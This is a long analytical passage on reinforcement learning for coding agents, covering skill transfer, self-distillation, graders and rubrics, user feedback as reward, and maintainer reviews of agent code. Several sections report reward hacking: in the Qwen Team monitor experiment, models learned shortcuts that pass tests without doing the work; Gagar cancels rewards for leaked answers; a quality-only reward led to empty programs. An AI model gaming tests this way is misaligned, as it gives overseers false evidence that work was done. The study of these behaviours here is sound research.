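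Xiaomi did test a smaller kind of transfer, from one harness to another. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its context. Xiaomi trained with four simple harnesses and tested with three others: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. The average DeepSWE score with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. In a separate experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, RL produced these average gains, in percentage points:

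| Coding test | Four practised harnesses | Three unfamiliar harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Xiaomi's own coding test | 7.4 | 3.9 |

At least half of the gain carried over on each test. But a new harness is a modest change, because the model is still fixing the same kinds of code.

Xiaomi also trained separate copies of the 9-billion-parameter model on coding, cybersecurity, office work and web design. RL on about 1,000 office tasks raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line jobs, from 37.1% to 52.8%, a larger gain than the 8.4 points on office tasks like those it had practised. Command-line work may not have been entirely new to the model, because Xiaomi's office environments can include command-line tools. The published scores cover each copy only in its own domain, so they don't show whether practice at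 coding helps with office work.

### From easier tasks to harder and longer ones

If skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, developers can avoid much of the cost of building environments with tasks that take weeks. To study a related question, Xi and colleagues sorted the tasks in each environment into easy and hard according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. The table shows that model's scores on the hard tasks.

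| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| Questions with a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| Crafting | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Household chores | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| Grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the gain that training on hard tasks did. This suggests that easy tasks can teach a model much of what it needs in a familiar setting. But hard tasks are not necessarily long, and every test allowed at most 20 turns, so the result does not show that training on tasks lasting an afternoon prepares an agent for a project lasting a month. The *CodeMidas* model's progress at rebuilding whole programs is more relevant to that question, because the model had practised on much smaller pieces of code.

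When agents were tested on shopping tasks, errors in keeping track of earlier events made up 4.3% of failures for those trained on shopping, but 21.9% for those trained on other tasks. This skill, which long projects depend on, seems to carry over poorly to new kinds of work.

### What a decisive transfer experiment would hold fixed

A decisive experiment would keep the starting model, the learning method, the number of tasks and the number of attempts the same, and change only how many kinds of work the tasks cover. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model on 4,000 bug-fixing tasks, another on 1,000 tasks from each of four kinds of work, and a third on 250 from each of 16. The three sets of tasks would need to be equally difficult for the starting model and have equally reliable graders. They would then test all three copies on kinds of work not included in any of their training,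 from repairing a web server to finding out what a customer needs.

If scores on unfamiliar work rose steadily with the number of kinds of work a model trained on, that would favour the data view, and flat scores would count against it. The test should also count how many attempts each copy of the model needs to learn a new kind of work, because varied practice might help a model learn faster without improving its first attempt.

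The Meta experiment comes near this design. Its main comparison fixed training at 150 steps and repeated every run, but it changed which environment the model practised in while keeping the number of environments constant. Xi and colleagues varied the number of environments, but each added environment also meant more tasks and more training. Xiaomi has released about 7,000 tasks in four domains and a common starting model, so outside researchers could run a small version of this design. They could train one copy of the model on 900 coding tasks and another on 300 tasks each from coding, cybersecurity and web design, then test both on office work.

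### Practice at learning from earlier tasks

Mechanize's founders expected varied RL to lead to learning on the job as well, and *Connect the Dots* (2026) tests a version of that prediction. It gives a model several tasks in a row and trains the model with RL to do better on the later ones.

In the experiment, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, was trained separately on three kinds of problem: discovering equations, controlling a system and navigating a grid. The test sequences had eight tasks, more than the training sequences, and the environments had different settings from those in training. The trained models earned higher rewards on later tasks than on earlier ones, which is some evidence that RL can teach a model to use recent experience. However, each domain had only one training run, and the improvement from task to task is still in-context learning.

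In the same project, training on a grid game also improved results in a simulated command-line terminal. This would strongly support the data view if the model had learned a general habit of exploring and remembering, but *Connect the Dots* does not establish why the results improved. The model may just have become better at following instructions or using its turns.

A software version of this test would give an agent issues from one repository in the order they arose. Researchers would compare its scores with those of the same agent on the same issues with its notes and earlier sessions erased, because rising scores alone might only mean that later issues were easier. If the agent with its history did better and its lead grew with each issue, it would be building the kind of understanding Naur called a theory of the program. The researchers would also have to check that it was not just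 copying earlier fixes.

### Learning from users' accepted edits

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, updates the weights of its autocomplete model after deployment. The model suggests edits while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. Cursor turns these responses into rewards, trains the model on them, releases the updated version and collects new responses. It has to repeat this cycle quickly because this form of reinforcement learning works best with responses to the current model's suggestions.

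To see what such a model learns, suppose an accepted edit earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If users accept a certain edit with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the estimated chance that the user will accept it is at least 25%. Nobody has to build an environment or write a test for this training.

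However, all users share one set of weights, and each update combines their responses, so the model learns what users as a whole accept most often. "Customer" may mean a hospital group at one company and a single patient at another. Responses from the two companies push the weights in opposite directions, and neither company supplies a large enough share of the responses to have much effect. The model can still treat the companies differently if the files it reads show which meaning applies, but then it relies on in-context learning.

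Cursor could avoid this conflict by keeping separate weights for each company. But a firm with 20 programmers would then have to supply all the responses itself, and RL might need far more than 20 people could give. Online learning therefore helps much more with habits that many programmers share than with the local knowledge Patel considers so important.

### Moving a session's lessons into the weights

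On-policy self-distillation could learn more from each session. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. In self-distillation the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher has the session in its context. Patel named this as a possible route to learning on the job. For the subscription company it would work as follows:

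1. During a session, the sales team explains to the agent that a hospital group needs a different plan for each department.
2. The developer gives the student a related task, such as designing the invoicing tables, without showing it the session. The student writes an attempt.
3. The teacher reads the session, the task and the student's attempt. At each token, it calculates how probable it would have made every possible next token.
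4. An optimiser adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. The developer repeats this with new attempts and other related tasks, until the student behaves much as if it had read the session.

The method is "on-policy" because it corrects the student's own attempts, including the mistakes it actually makes. Suppose that at one point the student has to choose between a separate table of subscriptions and a single column. It gives the separate table a probability of 30%, and the teacher gives it 90%. A common measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is:

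0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

The gap falls to zero when the two agree. Unlike GRPO, self-distillation gives a separate correction at every token and needs no grader, so it might work with a single conversation.

The student can learn only what the teacher inferred from the session. If the teacher inferred something wrong about the sales team, training puts that error into the student's weights. The developer also has to choose the related tasks well, because practice only on invoices may not change how the agent designs the sign-up page. Training also changes weights that other skills depend on, so it could make the model worse at something else.

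Xiaomi and *Connect the Dots* both use a similar method, except that the teachers have had extra training instead of reading an extra session. *Connect the Dots* uses it to combine three specialist models into one. Xiaomi uses it after RL to add skills that are hard to grade, such as developing large games. Sometimes Xiaomi starts the student partway through a recorded session and has it write only the next turn, so that an early mistake cannot ruin the whole attempt.

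The larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE fell from 72.6% at the end of RL to 71.9% after this stage, while the smaller model's rose from 65.7% to 67.9%. *MiMo-V2.6* is evidence that distillation can follow RL without much loss of coding skill. But the teacher models had learned from large collections of graded tasks or demonstrations, so these scores cannot show whether a model can learn something lasting from one week with one customer.

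### Changing the weights or storing experience

An agent can also keep its weights fixed and store notes on past attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) compared this approach with RL on 12 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive models. A program called AIDE stored a large model's earlier solutions and prompted it to improve on them, while RL changed the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Each contest required a separate RL training run, which usually took one to three days on eight graphics processors.

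They report that the small model did better on 8 of the 12 contests and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE by an average of 22%. Letting GPT-4o use AIDE for 100 hours instead of 24 made little difference. In a fairer comparison, which keeps the model the same, the small model scored higher with RL than with AIDE on all 12 contests.

The test favoured RL in one respect, because the official grader's score was part of the reward during training and the same grader then picked the best of the trained model's last 128 attempts. An agent that has to choose its entry without seeing that score is at a disadvantage. The large models also date from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of stored experience.

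Yang and colleagues also had to correct the learning method's bias toward fast programs. In an hour, a computer can run a one-minute program 60 times but a ten-minute program only six times, so faster programs had more influence on the updates. Multiplying each update by the program's running time cancels this bias, and it improved the best solutions by about 4% on average. Giving partial credit for steps such as loading the data improved them by 22%. The bias toward fast programs could also teach a coding agent to prefer a quick patch to a fix that takes an hour to test.

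Kaggle contests meet Patel's condition of being repeatable. The study shows that for such tasks, changing the weights can help more than keeping notes, even for a much smaller model. Because each contest had its own training run, the study did not test whether learning from one contest would give an agent a head start on the next.

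## Training experiments on rewarding judgement, taste and communication

Kaggle's grader scores every entry, so RL had a reliable reward, but no program scores an engineer's choice of database schema or the question she asks the sales team before choosing it. Developers who want to train these skills with RL need graders that assess what tests miss. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes four attempts to build them.

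The team wants a grader to be cheap enough to run on the huge number of attempts that RL needs. It should also be faithful to what the user wanted, and robust, meaning that its judgements stay accurate while a model trains to score well on them. In the team's view, most existing graders meet only two of these demands:

| Grader | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Robust under training |
|---|---|---|---|
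| Tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

### Intent that never reached the record

The data often leaves out part of what a user wants. The Qwen Team found that some tasks built from GitHub had instructions only a few words long, and others referred to a private Slack discussion. The purpose of a change can also depend on an in-person conversation, the project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations. A grader with access only to the repository and the model it grades both have to infer all this. A company could fix some of these cases by giving both access to the chat.

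In other cases, a chat would not help. The team argues that people often cannot state what they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out, and that these counterexamples are hard to predict. The subscription company's sales staff may have had no view on customers with two plans until the hospital group asked for two. A grader for the schema would need the same foresight that the agent is supposed to learn from it.

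### Tests with a monitor

For bug fixes taken from GitHub, the Qwen Team kept hidden tests as the grader and tried to remove bad tasks first. An AI judge explored each repository, ran commands, and decided whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. Against human labels, the judge's F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) was 91 to 95 for clarity but only 75 to 81 for whether the tests matched, which is harder to judge because it requires working out what the tests check. As in the audit of SWE-Gym, faulty tasks were most common among those the model never solved. RL on the filtered tasks gave better results on two versions of SWE-bench and about the same on a third.

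Even with sound tests, a model can pass without doing the intended work, and during RL, models learned shortcuts that let them do this. The team added a monitor that reviews everything a model did during an attempt and penalises suspicious shortcuts. An AI reviewer regularly inspects fresh attempts, and the team adds new shortcuts that keep recurring to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two.

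| Share of attempts (%) | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All that passed the tests | 68.79 | 61.09 |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, which passed nearly 8 points more often, even though the monitored model produced clean solutions 20 points more often.

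In the introduction, the team credits this rise to the task filter and the monitor together, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor. The same monitor also classifies solutions as clean, so a solution that uses a shortcut it misses would count as clean. A clean solution may also be badly designed, because "clean" means only that the model reached it by legitimate means. The experiment is good evidence that developers can make a test-based reward more robust, but it provides no evidence about taste.

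### Rubrics and a live browser

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click, so the Qwen Team had a language model grade pages against a rubric, a checklist of about 26 items per task. About 38% of the items concerned whether the page worked, and most of the others covered its content, appearance, layout and ease of use.

This judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual match-ups. A ranking averaged over hundreds of tasks can be accurate even when many individual verdicts are wrong. GRPO depends on the individual verdicts, so agreement on match-ups matters more for training, although ties may explain part of the disagreement.

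A judge that sees only code and screenshots also cannot tell what happens when somebody uses the page. The team's next version works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and the page, and plans a full list of actions, such as filling in a form or opening a menu.
2. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records the result.
3. A judge model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

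In RL, this interactive judge led to higher test scores than the two judges that did not use the page. The team also used it to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then trained a model to imitate the winning attempts. The model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84. This gain combines the effects of the judge and the extra training, but unlike most results in this area, it was measured by people rather than by the judge that selected the training examples.

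### Users' replies as a reward

Users know best what they wanted, and their replies to an agent often show whether they got it. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as approval, rejection or neither, counting a reworded request for the same thing as a rejection. It also recorded whether the engineer's verdict was fair, since people sometimes reject work that follows their instructions exactly.

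After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Of the negative replies, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% about misunderstandings of the request.

The team trained a model on these sessions in three ways. The simplest was to imitate everything the assistant had done. Another gave approved work slightly more weight and rejected work slightly less. The third, Span-KTO, treats everything the assistant did in response to one request as a unit and calculates:

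r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy)

If the model becomes twice as likely to produce that stretch of work, r rises from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training raises r for work that users approved and lowers it for work they rejected, measured against a running average. The model only imitates neutral stretches.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on Aone-bench, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for plain imitation. Aone-bench tests software engineering at the company, and outsiders cannot inspect it. All three models trained on the same sessions, so familiarity with the company's code does not by itself explain the difference there.

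Rejected work was useful too. When the team gave it no weight in the second method, the average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell to 37.2%, below the 41.8% from plain imitation. A session that ends in a complaint still contains many competent steps, and the user's reply does not show which step went wrong.

The team also had an AI agent score how the models behaved on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the models failed to solve, Span-KTO scored 26.5% higher than imitation on communication because it explained problems more clearly. On tasks they solved, the gains on all six measures were between 0.5% and 6.8%. This is a promising result for a skill that tests don't measure, but an AI did the scoring, and the benchmark has no customer who needs to understand the explanation.

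User feedback also reflects only what the user knows at the time. If the engineer at the subscription company had asked for the "plan" column, she would probably have accepted it, and the complaint would have come from someone else two years later.

### An agent that inspects whole programs

Even hundreds of tests may not cover a complete program that an agent writes from a specification. To grade such programs, the Qwen Team used a second agent, which turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own checks, and gives an overall score.

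To check these scores, the team compared them with results from existing test suites on 104 tasks, each with up to four candidate programs. With the original instructions plus an order to run tests, the grader chose the program with the best test results 57.9% of the time. More careful instructions, which included trying the program from start to finish and not repairing the code being graded, raised this to 67.4%. A longer list of rules lowered it to 59.6%.

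The team then trained a smaller model to imitate programs written by a stronger one:

| Training examples | Number | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the grading agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All available | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the stronger model. Selecting examples with the grader added 1.9 points. Using about twice as many unselected examples instead added slightly more, but took more compute. In this experiment, a developer could use more data in place of a better grader.

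The experiment judged the grading agent against the test suites. It can therefore show that the agent predicts test results without having the tests, which is useful when nobody has written any, but not that the agent recognises qualities tests do not measure, such as a design that will be easy to change.

### Shifting credit among solutions that pass

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, tried to reward those qualities directly. Their method, Gagar, was part of the RL that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2.6 models. A grading agent reads all attempts at a task side by side, runs extra checks where needed, and ranks the ones that passed. It gives each of them 1 to 5 points on five criteria:

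| Criterion | Weight | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.30 | Solves the cause of the problem, not a symptom |
| Precision | 0.25 | Changes the right places and covers every case |
| Minimality | 0.20 | Makes only the edits that the task needs |
| Side effects | 0.15 | Leaves other behaviour unchanged |
| Conventions | 0.10 | Reuses the project's existing structures and style |

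The grader sorts the solutions into three tiers and gives each a factor between 0 and 1. Suppose that four of eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.5, and this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so each pass starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The grader puts solutions A and B in the top tier, and C and D in the middle one. With the factors from Xiaomi's smaller model, the calculation is:

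| Solution | Factor | Advantage × factor | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.571 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.540 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.254 |
| Total | | 1.575 | 2.000 |

The factors alone would reduce the total credit for passing from 2 to 1.575, while the total for the four failures would stay at −2. Gagar therefore multiplies each result by 2/1.575 ≈ 1.27, which restores the total to 2. Solution A now counts two and a half times as much as D.

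When Dong and colleagues left out this last step, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 training steps, and the model's benchmark results became erratic. When they included it, the average grew only to 69,900 tokens.

They also trained the smaller model with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards for comparison. Its score on DeepSWE fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, where they stopped the run. The Gagar version scored 62.2% at step 28 and later reached 63.4%. Rewarding better solutions also seems to have helped the model solve more tasks, though some of the benefit may come from the grader cancelling the reward for any attempt it detects using a leaked answer.

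Claude Opus 5 rated the quality of solutions to 30 DeepSWE tasks without being told which model had written them. It gave the Gagar version an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the other version 3.70, and among passing solutions it chose Gagar's in 69.8% of comparisons. But Claude used the same five criteria as the grader in training, and the comparison comes from step 28, when the other version had already badly deteriorated. Dong and colleagues report no ratings from human reviewers.

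The subscription company's schema shows what these criteria could miss. If the grader has no information about future customers, it might give the single "plan" column 5 points on every criterion, because the column meets the request with the smallest possible change. The separate table of subscriptions might get only 3 for minimality. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion, so the table would drop to the middle tier and training would favour the column. Gagar also uses only tasks on which some attempts fail. If all eight attempts passed, as in the earlier version of this example, Gagar would not compare the two designs.

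### Quality scores and length

Gagar ranks only solutions that pass the tests, with good reason, since rewarding quality alone can teach a model to write programs that do nothing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. In one of them, a project called REAL, training on code quality alone led the model to write empty programs or only comments, because an automatic analyser finds few faults in such programs. The RL methods in the review that avoided this result all combined the reward for quality with one for correctness.

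Code length affects many measures of quality, because longer code tends to contain more comments and branches. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour longer answers. Kadam cites work on chatbots in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. A model could therefore raise its readability score just by writing more, and Kadam found no study that controls for length when a model judges the readability of code. Some rewards favour shorter code instead. Minimality makes up a fifth of the score in Gagar, so part of its advantage may come from patches that are shorter but no better designed.

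The review also casts doubt on the Qwen Team's view that language models are faithful judges. In one test, the models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python. In other experiments, renaming variables or adding comments changed a judge's score.

Kadam then reran 66 of the techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. As a baseline, he gave the untrained model as many calls as each technique used and kept the best-ranked answer. An automatic analyser did much of the ranking. Only one technique beat this baseline on its own main target by more than the margin of error, and chance alone would produce about one such result. Much of the reported progress may therefore come from extra attempts rather than better judgement. Kadam is the review's only author, and a language model did the screening. He checked the model's decisions, and a second person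 agreed with 91% of a sample of its first-stage choices.

Speed is easier to reward than readability because a computer can time a program. *RLPF* (2026) compares a reward for correctness alone with one that also includes running time. When the reward was for correctness alone, 36.6% of the correct programs were no faster than a baseline program, compared with 15.0% when it included running time. The experiment used a single random seed, but it suggests that RL can teach a quality beyond correctness when that quality can be measured objectively. Nobody has an objective measure of how good a schema is.

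### Asking before building

An agent can sometimes avoid a bad design by asking a question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes CLARITI, a model trained with rewards to ask about incomplete software tasks before work begins. The training favoured relevant questions that the user could answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5's result of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often brought no improvement or made the result worse, because irrelevant answers filled the agent's context.

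Knowing which question to ask is harder. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in their behaviour. For the subscription company, it would ask whether a customer can have two plans if one program allowed this and another did not. If every program assumed one plan per customer, it would not ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, and proposes a method that keeps only those whose answers would change the program. The method uses each answer to choose the next question or to stop. Across four coding agents, it had the best F1 score of the methods compared, and it also did better than Claude Code when both used the same underlying model.

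These methods make agents better at finding gaps in a request. An experienced engineer also knows whom to ask, and can tell from a hesitant answer that the sales team has not thought about the question.

Most of this work relies on simulated users with weak links to real people. *ClarEval* (2026) has perhaps the strongest link. Its simulated user follows a fixed script based on what human annotators said each task was meant to achieve. The content of its answers therefore reflects human judgement, but this does not show whether real customers would answer the same way. A scripted user forgets a requirement or changes its mind halfway through only if somebody wrote that into the script.

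In *SWE-Clar* (2026), nine coding models have to question a client about 100 incomplete requests and then build the software. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, judges the answers, and is also one of the nine models tested. Separate acceptance tests check the finished programs, so the judge cannot distort the whole result. But success at questioning this client shows that an agent can get information from a language model, which may be more patient and consistent than a sales manager. Erdil's complaint that simulated customers all do the same few things also applies here.

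Recorded conversations would allow a better check of simulated users. Researchers could stop a real conversation where the agent asks a question, let the simulated user answer, and compare its answer with the person's. This would need material like the Qwen Team's working sessions.

### Taste or a grader's taste

People also pick up taste by working beside someone who has it, as Polanyi argued, so a model learning to please a grader is not in itself a problem. But what the model learns must still hold when a different judge assesses the work, or when the work faces a demand the grader never considered.

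By that standard, the evidence is best for web pages, where human ratings improved after an AI judge chose the training examples. Span-KTO meets a limited version of it, because learning from users' reactions raised scores on tests that those users had no part in. Gagar's evidence is weaker, since one language model replaced another but the criteria stayed the same. Kadam's results are discouraging, because the training methods he reran clearly beat his baseline only in the number of faults found by the same analysers that had guided the training.

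Models can therefore learn a grader's preferences, which people sometimes share. None of these experiments shows that a model has learned more about designing a large program than what is on the grader's checklist. Two more direct tests are whether maintainers would accept the code and how much work it takes to change later.

### Graders as data and as method

If the learning method stays fixed and a company can buy any data it can afford, a better grader is part of what it can buy. Rubrics, users' replies and expert rankings then all count as data, because they contain human judgements that earlier training sets lacked. The web-page results would also support the data view, since the model improved when the team chose training examples with a judge that could use the page.

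A grader can also be seen as part of the learning method, because it determines what a model learns from each attempt. Span-KTO and plain imitation used the same sessions, so the 13.3-point difference on Aone-bench came from how the team used the engineers' reactions. Gagar's rankings were not safe to train on until the update rule was changed. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score the intermediate steps of an attempt against a rubric, which gives the agent more to learn from than a pass or fail at the end.

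*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a grader that comes from a better method. For each bug, the agent writes a fix and a test for that fix. The training software then makes faulty versions of the fix and rewards the agent for each one the test catches. This teaches the agent to check its own work, using 230 existing issues and no new human labels.

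On 270 other issues, the share of fixes accepted by the agent's tests that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so more than half were still wrong after training. The share of issues solved at the first attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, though part of that gain came from an earlier stage of imitation. RL that rewarded only correct fixes improved the agent's ability to tell good fixes from bad ones by about a third as much. Mohsin and colleagues still relied on the benchmark's tests to decide which fixes were faulty.

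The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so developers must keep rebuilding their graders as models improve. A supporter of the data view would see this as ongoing work that AI can help to reduce, as the reviewer that looks for new shortcuts already does. A supporter of the algorithms view would see it as a sign of a problem with the algorithms. People game targets too, but an engineer who understands why a customer wants something does not need a new rule for every shortcut.

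Much depends on whether graders improve as fast as the models they grade. The Qwen Team compared four models as graders of whole programs. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best candidate 70.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%, so a better model can make a noticeably better grader. The team could measure this only because test suites identified the best candidate. To compare graders on a schema that has to last for years, developers would first need a way to find out which grader was right.

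## Expert reviews and follow-up tests of agents' code

The maintainers of a software project decide which changes to accept and are responsible for the code afterward, so their verdicts are a more direct check on an agent's code than tests or a language model's score. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' verdicts with test results on the same code.

### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passed the tests

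METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 pull requests that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They either accepted each pull request on GitHub or requested changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

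The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had already merged them. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's solutions, its corrected score is 34/68 = 50%. A solution that failed the benchmark's tests counts as rejected.

On average, the maintainers' score was 24.2 points below the test score with the correction and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would send back roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

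The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. That would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is too large for it to matter much.

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: poor code quality (such as wordy code or disregard for the project's standards), damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. Some solutions had therefore passed the tests without fixing the issue, so taste explains only part of the gap. The table shows how the reasons differed between models. It also gives two METR estimates of each model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time), one based on the tests and the other on the maintainers' verdicts.

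| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | (first in the series) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | Many more passes, but also more solutions that passed the tests and did not fix the issue |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min | Hardly more acceptances, but more of the failures concerned only code quality |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min | Mostly better code quality |
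| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

METR warns that these time horizons are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the estimates extrapolate beyond them. It trusts only the finding that the horizons are much longer when tests judge the code than when maintainers do.

### Why the slower improvement is weak evidence

The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. This would support the algorithms view if it held up, because it would suggest that training against tests does little for the qualities that tests miss.

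But the trend is based on five models, and the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. Much of the difference also depends on GPT-5, a late model with weak code quality. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varies by project. Maintainers' scores rose over 20 points a year slower than test scores in Sphinx and pytest, but 12 points a year faster in scikit-learn.

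Joel Becker, one of the study's researchers, was more optimistic, arguing that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, going from Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 8 minutes to 50 would take about 2.6 doublings, or 8 to 16 months. However, this assumes that agents' code improves in the qualities maintainers look for as fast as in everything else, and METR's data cannot show whether it does.

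### Prompting as a third explanation

METR says it is not claiming that agents cannot satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting and set-up could probably fix many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

A third possible explanation, besides a shortage of data and a weak learning method, is that a model can already write code that fits a project but doesn't because nobody told it what the maintainers want. If so, a page of project rules and one round of comments should close most of the gap without further training.

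METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller forerunner of the maintainer study, found many faults of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to merge. The four that passed the maintainers' tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish one of these four, a third of the average time the original work had taken. Telling the model to add tests and documentation might have saved much of that time.

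Poor prompting explains other rejections less well. When a solution leaves the problem described in the issue unfixed, the agent had already been told what to fix, although a reviewer's comment might still have helped it succeed. Poor prompting doesn't explain the flaw in the subscription company's schema either. Someone could have told the agent to allow several plans per customer, but that person would have been making the design judgement for it.

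Other features of the study affect its results in different directions. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request, and the issues were old. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The original human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about larger designs. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

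### Changing code that an agent wrote

A maintainer judges a change when it arrives, but a poor design often causes trouble only when somebody has to change the code again. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested for this directly. (The lead researcher is Shaswat Patel of New York University, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) Their framework, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two steps:

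1. The researchers delete the contents of the functions that the task concerns, but keep each function's name and inputs. An agent rewrites the functions from a description. Its version enters the experiment only if it passes the tests for existing behaviour and does not already solve the benchmark's issue.
2. The agent then attempts that issue twice, starting once from the original human-written functions and once from the agent-written ones. The instructions and the hidden tests are the same both times.

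The table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

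Agents did worse on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Many of the individual figures are uncertain because each model ran only once per task and version. A single task shifts the result by 6.2 points on FeatBench, where the comparison covers only 16 tasks, and by 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The pooled result is more reliable. In 454 cases the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and 64% of those successes started from the human code, compared with the roughly 50% expected if authorship made no difference.

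The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. These drops are real but modest, at least after one round of agent work. Patel and colleagues expect them to grow as agents repeatedly build on their own code, but their two-step design could not test this.

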